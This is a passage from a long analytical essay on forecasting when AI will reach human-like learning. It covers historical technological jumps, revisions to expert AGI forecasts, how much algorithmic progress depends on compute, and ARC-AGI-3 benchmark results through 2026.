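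These counts overstate how common jumps are, because the group chose its cases from around ninety suggestions of possible sudden changes. Even so, only about a third of the trends contained a clear jump of more than a century's progress. Trends averaged one such jump per thousand years, which implies a chance of about 2% over 20 years. The modern rate must be higher, since nine of the ten jumps happened between 1858 and 1987.

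Several famous breakthroughs had little effect on the trends one would expect them to change. Penicillin did not produce a sudden drop in American syphilis deaths equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. The best chess program's rating made no jump that large between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet's error rate was not a jump that large either, compared with the previous two years of progress in the same image-recognition contest, though two years is a short baseline.

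Trends built from many small advances rarely jump. If engineers make about 100 independent, equally valuable improvements a year, the yearly number will usually vary by only about ten. If they instead make one big advance a year on average, more than a third of years will have none and about a quarter will have two or more. Forecasters can extend the long-run rate in both cases, but they have no past rate to extend when a milestone depends on one particular advance that nobody has made.

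Some jumps in one measure can be predicted from trends in another. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, when two pilots flew across non-stop in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't compete for this record until they could fly some 1,600 miles.

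The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, is an even clearer case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must go extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to succeed was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Forecasters could have predicted this by plotting the speed of rockets, but not from the record for transatlantic delivery.

Nuclear weapons had no such trend leading up to them. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a recently discovered physical process. Grace notes that people seem to have understood that such weapons were possible only when it was already worth spending enormous sums to build them.

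High-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance, surprised physicists because a theory from 1957 seemed to rule them out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found one that worked at around that limit, and a year later they found another that worked above 90. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year before the discovery, and it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. The discovery's lasting effect was to speed up progress, as the arrival of reasoning models did in AI.

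### What experts said just before a breakthrough

In a 1908 speech, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew a powered aeroplane in 1903. Wright said the experience had made him distrust his own judgement and avoid predictions.

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in September 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved one in December 1942.

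Rutherford was right about the method physicists were using at the time. Firing particles at atoms took far more energy than it released. But he wrongly assumed that nobody would find a different method. This is a reason to assess experts' opinions of current techniques separately from their predictions of when those techniques will be replaced, whether the predicted date is early or late.

But the Wright and Rutherford stories are weak evidence about experts in general. People remember them because both men were proved wrong so quickly. Hardly anyone remembers a scientist who correctly said that something would not happen for fifty years, and many predictions of breakthroughs that never came have also been forgotten. Wright's story also relies on his own memory of a private remark, which he recounted seven years later, when the outcome was known.

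Testing whether experts tend to err in one direction requires collecting their predictions regardless of how they turned out. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to do this for AI in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They went through a database of 257 predictions and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts and amateurs gave similar dates, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

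This pattern is a reason for caution about relying on an expert's date, and Sutskever's 5 to 20 years partly overlaps with the traditional answer. Careful forecasters could also produce the pattern, because the median wait for a single discovery at a known, constant rate stays the same however long people have already waited. The similarity between experts and amateurs is a stronger reason for doubt, because it suggests that knowing the field didn't help people guess how long the wait would be.

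### Whether big ideas show up in AI's trends

The trends that people now extend are too short to show how the transformer affected progress. METR's series of time horizons, for instance, starts in 2019, two years after researchers introduced the transformer.

Reasoning models are a better test. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the supposed cause of this acceleration, in September 2024, five months after its estimated start. There may be too few leading models each year to date the change precisely, or something else may also have contributed.

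After two years of growing 90% faster, the index would be 1.8 years ahead of its old trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts counts as a jump. But an error of nearly two years after only two years is serious for someone forecasting when AI will automate programming.

At least one person described the idea in advance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, argued in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 that models would gain a great deal from learning to think at length. He may have known what his former colleagues were working on. Outsiders took longer to recognize the change. Kokotajlo kept his AGI median at 2027 throughout 2024, then moved it to 2028 in February 2025. He mentioned the slowdown in pre-training as a likely influence, although reasoning models had been out for five months by then.

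A second bend in the trend may have come in October 2025, with the near-doubling in the rate of improvement that METR reported at Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the models' scores had been rising by about 15 points a year and then rose by about 29. But when METR tried different assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the recent rate ranged from 1.1 times the earlier one, which is hardly a bend, to 2.9 times.

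So far, big ideas in AI seem to have made trends steeper without producing a sudden jump. A better learning method might do the same, though benchmarks that measure a system's skill when it is first used could miss a jump in how quickly it learns.

### How trend forecasts have moved

People who follow AI trends professionally have repeatedly changed their predicted dates for AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates given by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's median went from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 by November of that year, then stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 for the next five years. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025.

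The table combines these figures with the group's later updates. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AGI dates for April 2026 are approximate because Kokotajlo and colleagues said only that the dates had moved about a year and a half earlier.

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
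| AGI | July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| Automated coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | About the end of 2028 | After 2028 |
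| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

The summary Lifland and colleagues published in November gives a 35% to 65% chance that AGI will arrive before 2028, but no new median date.

In the nine months after the group published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast about two and a half years later, and Lifland moved his about three and a half years later. Both then moved their forecasts earlier. Some of these changes had little to do with AI itself. Lifland's two-year shift in July 2025 came partly from correcting the group's model and partly from evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down.

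People can easily exaggerate the changes by confusing different milestones, or by confusing a forecast's most likely year with its median. Early in 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back a prediction for 2027. But 2027 was the year the group had considered most likely, and his median was already 2028. The most likely year usually comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates.

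Forecasters should revise their forecasts whenever they learn something, but if they are using the evidence well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Kokotajlo's dates have moved both earlier and later since 2022. Lifland's moved 29 years earlier in about four years, and almost every revision was in that direction, which suggests that each one was too small. Lifland said in July 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about the wave of new forecasts in November 2026, many of which looked to him like revisions people should have made months earlier.

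Larger groups made the same kind of mistake. On Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of its users, the median date for the first general AI system was about half a century away in 2020. By 2025 it had moved to the early 2030s, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. That question also requires a robot to assemble a model car, so its date isn't directly comparable with the ones above.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other questions. The superforecasters expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. In 2026, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

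Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found the same ranking. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts were somewhat closer. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd's own forecast from March 2025 correctly said that the four main sources of progress would keep working, but his numerical estimates were too low.

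These results show that people have recently expected too little progress on tests, whereas Armstrong and Sotala found that many earlier predictions of human-level AI came too soon. Both can be true because a system can score well on a test and still be far from having the ability that people hoped the test would measure. Someone who thought AI would take longer to win an Olympiad gold medal should probably raise their forecasts of test scores, but has less reason to predict an earlier date for AI that learns like a human.

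### How wide an honest range should be

A forecaster's own revisions are a rough check on whether their range is wide enough. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved by about two years between January and August 2026, so a range only a year or two wide would be hard to trust. In the August post by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's 80% range was a little over three years wide, and Lifland's was about 43 years wide.

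Like Lifland's range, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* leaves room for the trend to fail. It gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. The trend in time horizons alone would support a date near the early end. The later dates allow for obstacles such as a lack of continual learning, and the chance of a date after 2045 partly reflects the possibility of being "fundamentally wrong about everything".

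For a human-like learner, the range should be at least that wide. Even the 22-fold ratio for a single discovery is too narrow, because it assumes the rate of discovery is known. Following trends closely doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the forecaster still has to judge whether the trend leads to the milestone.

### How soon a wrong forecast looks wrong

Trend forecasts have the advantage that they can be checked quickly. Suppose one person expects the best score on Epoch AI's index to rise by 14 points a year and another expects 6. After a year their predictions are 8 points apart, and the scores of a few new models will usually show who was closer.

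Suppose two people forecast the same discovery, one with a median of 10 years and the other with a median of 30. The first would give an 87% chance that nobody makes it in the next two years, and the second 95%. Two years without the discovery would therefore shift the odds between the two forecasts by only about 10%. Even ten years without it would turn even odds into only about 61 to 39 in favour of the slower forecast. An early discovery would favour the 10-year forecast by at most three to one.

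The *AI 2027* scenario shows how quickly people can check a detailed forecast based on trends. In April 2026 its authors judged that the world was moving about 65% as fast as the scenario, and by August they had raised that estimate to 70% to 90%. In November, METR's report led them to conclude that the speed-up from AI research assistance was five months ahead of the scenario. These measures aren't identical, but within seven months the authors had gone from thinking the scenario was too fast to thinking it was too slow.

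A bold claim about a discovery can be just as easy to check if it comes with near-term predictions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects Anthropic's prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. It also expects that by early 2027 AI will succeed more than half the time at tasks that take a skilled company engineer who is new to the problem a full working day. Models passed the eight-hour mark on METR's tidier tasks in February 2026, so that second prediction now looks slightly cautious.

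Quick checks can show that a forecaster is wrong about the speed of the trend, but not whether a month-long time horizon or a twentyfold speed-up in coding would amount to an automated coder. That may remain untested until AI reaches those levels. Sutskever's forecast is even harder to check, because he expects test scores to keep rising and has named no result that should appear by a particular year.

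### Whether there would be any warning

Even when a discovery is unpredictable, people can sometimes foresee its effects once it has happened. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945. Nobody could have predicted the date of the discovery from past trends in explosives, but anyone who understood it then had more than six years to prepare. With superconductors, about a year passed between the first surprising material and the big jump in the temperature at which they work.

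The gap between idea and product could be short for a new way of learning if, as Byrnes expects, companies can train systems that use it in the data centres they already have. Outsiders might also learn of the idea only when a product appeared. Szilard assigned his patent on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and AI companies have commercial reasons to keep their own ideas secret.

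Forecasters would have more warning if learning ability improved as rockets did, steadily but from a level too low to matter. Researchers could apply Patel's video game measure to successive models and extend the trend to the speed at which a person learns. This trend would be more useful than rising test scores to someone with Sutskever's view. A flat trend, however, would be poor evidence that the discovery was far off, since the chart of explosives was flat until 1945.

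## Whether new ideas depend on computing power

A forecaster who estimates when a discovery will come separately from the growth of computing power assumes that researchers could make the discovery with the machines they already have. If researchers need ever larger machines to find new ideas and show that they work, slower growth in computing power would delay the discovery too.

Someone has to think of a new idea, test it well enough to convince people, and then build a system large enough to benefit from it. These steps can take very different amounts of computing power, and people who disagree about whether new ideas depend on computing power are often talking about different steps.

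### What past breakthroughs used

Sutskever thinks that new ideas need fairly little computing power. He told Patel that AlexNet, which he helped create, was developed on two graphics processors, or GPUs. He said the transformer's inventors used between 8 and 64, which he guessed would equal about two of today's.

The original transformer paper reports that all its models were trained on one machine with eight GPUs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the computing for every model in the transformer paper, including variants trained only for comparison, and got about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. OpenAI used about 7,500 times as much to train GPT-3 three years later. The eight GPUs together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100, a chip AI companies were using by 2024. Sutskever's upper figure of 64 GPUs was therefore more than the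 transformer work used, and his general point holds.

Like the transformer, many other innovations needed relatively little computation to develop. Barnett listed 36 that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated how much computation the experiments behind each had required. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these still required many chips to test.

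These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and anything that companies kept secret. The compute used to develop each innovation has also been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as training GPT-3 took. But researchers tend to use whatever machines they have, so this growth doesn't prove that they need that much. The compute used to train leading models has grown even faster, so a typical innovation has taken a shrinking fraction of a full training run.

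### Having an idea and knowing that it works

Patel replied that the transformer didn't become famous immediately, and that people adopted it and built on it because it kept working with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how Safe Superintelligence, with less compute than its competitors, would know which of, say, 50 ideas was the next transformer.

Sutskever said his company, Safe Superintelligence, had more compute for research than people might think, because its competitors use much of theirs to serve customers. He added that a company doing something different doesn't need the largest possible scale to prove it. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, about twice what Safe Superintelligence had raised. Sutskever replied that the comparison depends on how a company uses its compute, and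 that the others divide theirs among many projects.

He said that some researchers in the 1990s had good ideas, but their computers could only run demonstrations too small to convince anyone. He thinks this is no longer the main obstacle because researchers now have the minimum amount of compute they needed, so further growth should make less difference to how quickly they find ideas.

The history of the transformer gives some support to the view that researchers can recognize a good new idea without large amounts of computing power, because the transformer's advantage was already large at the scale its inventors used. One estimate is that with about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a transformer needed 20 to 50 times less compute than an LSTM, the older kind of language model, to perform equally well. Larger tests helped persuade people to adopt the transformer, but a careful researcher could have seen that it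 was promising without them.

Another discovery depended much more on scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between making a model larger and giving it more data. The rule worked well at the sizes they had tested but gave too little data to larger models. Researchers at DeepMind corrected it in 2022 with a rule known as Chinchilla scaling, which a small group could hardly have found earlier. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction took two years partly because the mistake mattered little until models became huge, and partly because finding it required many expensive training runs.

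### How much of the gain appears only at large scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried to separate the contribution of ideas from that of compute in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient, a gain of a little over four factors of ten, while compute grew by about seven factors of ten. Measured this way, compute accounted for a little over 60% of the total improvement, and better methods for the rest.

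This division assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same score. Together, the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, made small models only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

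They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the gap between the two designs widened with scale. An LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending these trends to 10²² FLOP, roughly the scale of notable models in 2023, gave the following gains.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
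|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× |
| Other improvements | 2.6× |
| All together | About 3,360× |

The first two changes, whose value grows with scale, account for 88% of the total when counted in factors of ten. Much of what looked like a steady supply of new ideas may therefore have been one very good idea that became more valuable as companies bought more compute. This fits Sutskever's belief that progress depends on a few large discoveries. But it also means that people could have invented the transformer on eight GPUs and got only a fraction of its eventual benefit.

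The extrapolation is the weakest part of this result. The largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25%. Ho and colleagues had looked for changes in slope in their historical data and found a negligible effect. Historical data are not ideal for this test, though, because newer models usually have both better methods and more compute.

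*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past improvements have favoured large models and shows what this could mean in an extreme case. If C is capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute, forecasters usually assume that

C = A × T.

The alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where the smaller of A and T limits how much the methods help. If A and T are both 100, doubling A doubles capability under the first formula but does nothing under the second until compute grows as well. AI systems that suddenly produced much better methods would then have to wait for more hardware before those methods made a difference.

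The paper also offers a less worrying explanation for the pattern. Companies kept buying more compute, which may have led researchers to develop methods that suit large models. If compute stopped growing, researchers might concentrate on methods that help at a fixed scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a similar prediction, and finds that such methods exist but that the most valuable advances have tended to depend on scale.

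A rough calculation shows how much this matters to a forecast. Suppose again that a milestone needs a million times more effective compute and that methods improve threefold a year. If the growth of compute slows from fivefold to twofold a year, the wait lengthens from 5.1 years to 7.7, provided methods keep improving at the same rate. But if 88% of the yearly improvement in methods rises and falls with the growth of compute, the wait is 11 years. If compute stops growing altogether, the wait is 12.6 years in the first case and about a century in the second.

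The estimate of a century is far too pessimistic as a forecast because it assumes that nobody makes another discovery as large as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of 2017 models, the transformer was already equivalent to having about 77 times as much compute. A similar discovery today could bring a large gain on existing machines, even if most of its value came later.

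### Why estimates of the yearly rate differ

Estimates of how quickly methods improve range from about 30% to more than tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, got a much lower figure by training small models with the public methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025.

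| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | About 1.3× | Core learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the transformer itself |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Public methods and data, tested on small models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Selected methods since 2012, extrapolated to larger models |
| Ho and colleagues | About 3× | Pre-training, estimated from past models |
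| Epoch AI | 10× | All training, including reinforcement learning |

Much of the difference comes from data. Patel and Han found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better model designs only 3.7 times. Companies can improve data by filtering out poor text, paying experts to write examples, or having a large model produce examples for a smaller one. These improvements aren't the kind of discovery Sutskever is waiting for.

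Nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than the $43,000 GPT-2 cost in 2019. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better data by 8, better learning algorithms by 5, and more efficient use of the hardware by 2.5. By these estimates, attributing the whole saving to new ideas about learning would overstate their contribution more than a hundredfold.

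Measured progress also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a slightly simpler transformer, over which their advantage stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who used LSTMs for comparison could therefore measure rapid progress during years when nobody had a new idea.

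Some estimates of efficiency gains are also very noisy, because few companies publish how much compute they use. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, it would increase by a factor of more than 200 million in a year.

A high rate may be right for forecasting how quickly companies' models will improve, since customers don't care whether the improvement came from data or algorithms. The low estimates are more relevant to how often researchers find better ways for machines to learn, and they suggest that such ideas have been fairly rare since the transformer.

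### The limit set by experiments

Researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* found that methods that help large models did nothing for a small one or made it slightly worse. A group that could only run small experiments might therefore discard an idea that would work at large scale.

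*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. It estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, which describes how easily one input can replace another. This is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two are good substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other if it is below 1. At 0, a company needs them in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

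In their model, compute K and research labour L combine to give a total research effort of

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where σ is the elasticity and γ sets the importance of compute. Suppose that the two matter equally and that AI systems increase research labour a hundredfold while compute stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort rises 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't even double, and no amount of extra labour could make it do so.

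Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other, using data on wages, staff numbers and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted total research compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

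The answers are opposite because computing became much cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. As the price of each operation fell relative to wages, companies bought far more computing per researcher, as we would expect if computing can replace people. But their largest models grew so quickly that the cost of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests they couldn't replace those experiments with more researchers.

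Neither estimate is strong evidence. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, leaves the effect of experimental compute to future research.

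The two answers differ mainly over how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If tests at one thousandth of full size are reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size experiment. Better researchers, whether people or AI systems, might also learn to predict the results of large experiments from smaller tests, which would loosen the limit that computing power places on research.

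A new principle of learning might be easier to test than most improvements to language models. If it let a system learn an unfamiliar game from a few hours of play, researchers could see the difference without training the world's largest model. But if it worked only in networks about as complex as a human brain, small tests could miss it. This is hard to rule out because Sutskever is uncertain how much computing each neuron does.

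### Safe Superintelligence's agreement with Nvidia

Sutskever's own company, Safe Superintelligence, has since sought much more compute. In a joint statement on 27 July 2026, Safe Superintelligence and NVIDIA announced that an investment by NVIDIA and access to its next generation of chips would let Safe Superintelligence "increase its compute by an order of magnitude". They did not give a deadline or the size of the investment in the statement.

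The claim that this would happen within a year comes from news reports. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, attributed the 12-month figure to Safe Superintelligence. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) gave the same figure beside an image of the company's announcement on X. Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* cited a Bloomberg report that Nvidia had invested $5 billion.

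The agreement is consistent with what Sutskever told Patel eight months earlier, when he said that his company had enough compute to prove its ideas but that building the very best system takes much more. In the July statement, he described the company's research as "worthy of scaling up", which suggests that he thinks the ideas have passed their first tests. If so, his researchers found the ideas with modest resources and now need larger machines to develop them.

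Outsiders can't tell whether that is what happened. Safe Superintelligence might instead need more compute because its small experiments didn't settle whether the ideas work. Nvidia's staff saw some of the research before Nvidia invested, which is mildly encouraging, but Nvidia also gained a customer. Safe Superintelligence had until then relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. The agreement is good evidence that Sutskever wants to test or build something larger, but not that he has found the missing principle.

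### What each answer does to a timeline

If finding a new idea takes little compute, a small group could find it at any time, whether or not companies are still expanding their data centres. But if researchers need larger experiments to recognize the idea, they should be most likely to find it while compute is growing quickly, because each increase lets them test things they couldn't test before.

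To compare these cases, suppose the discovery would take a median of 10 years at today's pace, and compute grows fivefold a year for four more years before slowing. Suppose also that part of the yearly chance of discovery is proportional to the growth rate of compute, measured in factors of ten per year.

| Share of the chance that depends on growth | Median wait if growth slows to twofold | Median wait if growth stops |
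|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 10 years |
| Half | 12 years | 16 years |
| All | 18 years | None, because the chance never exceeds 24% |

The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the transformer, which took little compute to invent, and with the many discoveries on Barnett's list that took even less. The top row doesn't account for ideas like Chinchilla scaling, which people could test properly only with large models. Something near the middle row seems most plausible, so a slowdown around 2030 would probably delay the discovery by a few years but would not end the search.

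Computing power would still affect how soon a discovery produced a human-like learner. If a small group found the principle in 2032, it might need a partner with large data centres to build a system that uses it. That could take a year or two, or much longer if the new method needed more computing power than anyone had.

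## Whether the human-like learner is still missing, and whether it is needed

The waits calculated so far assume that nobody has found a way to make machines learn as people do. But Sutskever's remarks date from November 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The missing idea may have been partly found if models can now learn unfamiliar things as quickly as people and keep what they learn. Otherwise, forecasters still need to work out whether the events they care about could happen without it.

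### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is the closest thing to a public test of the gap. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released this set of small puzzle games in March 2026. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. That is close to Sutskever's human-like learner, though it doesn't require the system to become superhuman.

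The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to find out by acting. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on ideas that people can grasp without schooling, such as objects, shapes and gravity. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones, so the player has to remember them.

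The score for each level compares the number of actions the AI took, a, with a typical number for people who finished the level, h:

level score = (h/a)².

An AI that needs 100 actions where people need 10 scores 1%, and one that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this penalty applies to exploration too, so an action spent finding out what a key does counts as much as a mistake. Thinking is not penalized, later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. Using fewer actions than people earns a small, capped bonus.

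A total of 60% could therefore mean that the AI finished every level with about 1.3 times as many actions as people, or that it matched people on some levels and failed the rest.

The foundation says that humans can solve every game. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished all the levels. But OpenAI estimated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would have scored only 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

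### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

Software called a harness passes the game to the model and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company, and it lets the model carry forward only what it writes in visible notes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave the scores for May, when progress still looked negligible. The first large gain came in July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) recorded a second large gain two weeks later.

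| Month in 2026 | Model | Score on private games, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reported a score of 99.9% for Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that many reports compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The gap between those scores reflects the harness's better memory as well as the better model.

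Memory alone made a large difference. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

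The Standard figure is the right one for measuring progress since March. The Provider Adapter figure may be fairer for comparing a model with a person, since people don't forget their reasoning after each move. With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet has accepted general-purpose settings that every customer can use, as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

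Scores have continued to rise since September. ARC Prize's *Results* showed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% by late November. The table doesn't name the harness, and it lists the original GPT-6 at 99.95%, so we can't add these scores to the series above, but they do show that OpenAI's competitors caught up quickly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 97.5% about six weeks after Astra, which would be surprising if Astra's success depended on a secret principle of learning.

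Some of the rise may come from practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, although there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a researcher's private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with two other models. The foundation thinks that models had such practice for its two earlier benchmarks, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning without being told it. The foundation deliberately made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful. But a company that trained a model on thousands of strange games it had generated would produce something like Sutskever's first student, who excels at competitions by working through every known problem.

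Practice probably isn't the whole explanation. Models tended either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected them to need far more exploration than people even when they won. Models that work out unfamiliar rules after so few actions have closed part of the sample-efficiency gap that Patel described, at least within a single game.

### What a short game leaves out

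The foundation designed each game for a session of about 20 minutes, whereas Patel's video editor learns over six months. The games also have fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and Astra's score doesn't make it AGI. In most jobs, people must decide which goals matter and may wait weeks to find out whether they did well.

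The learning doesn't last, either. A standard model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, stay the same throughout a game, so everything it works out is in the text it can currently see. Unless somebody saves that text, the model starts its fifty-sixth game exactly as it started its first, while a person would have got better at new games by then.

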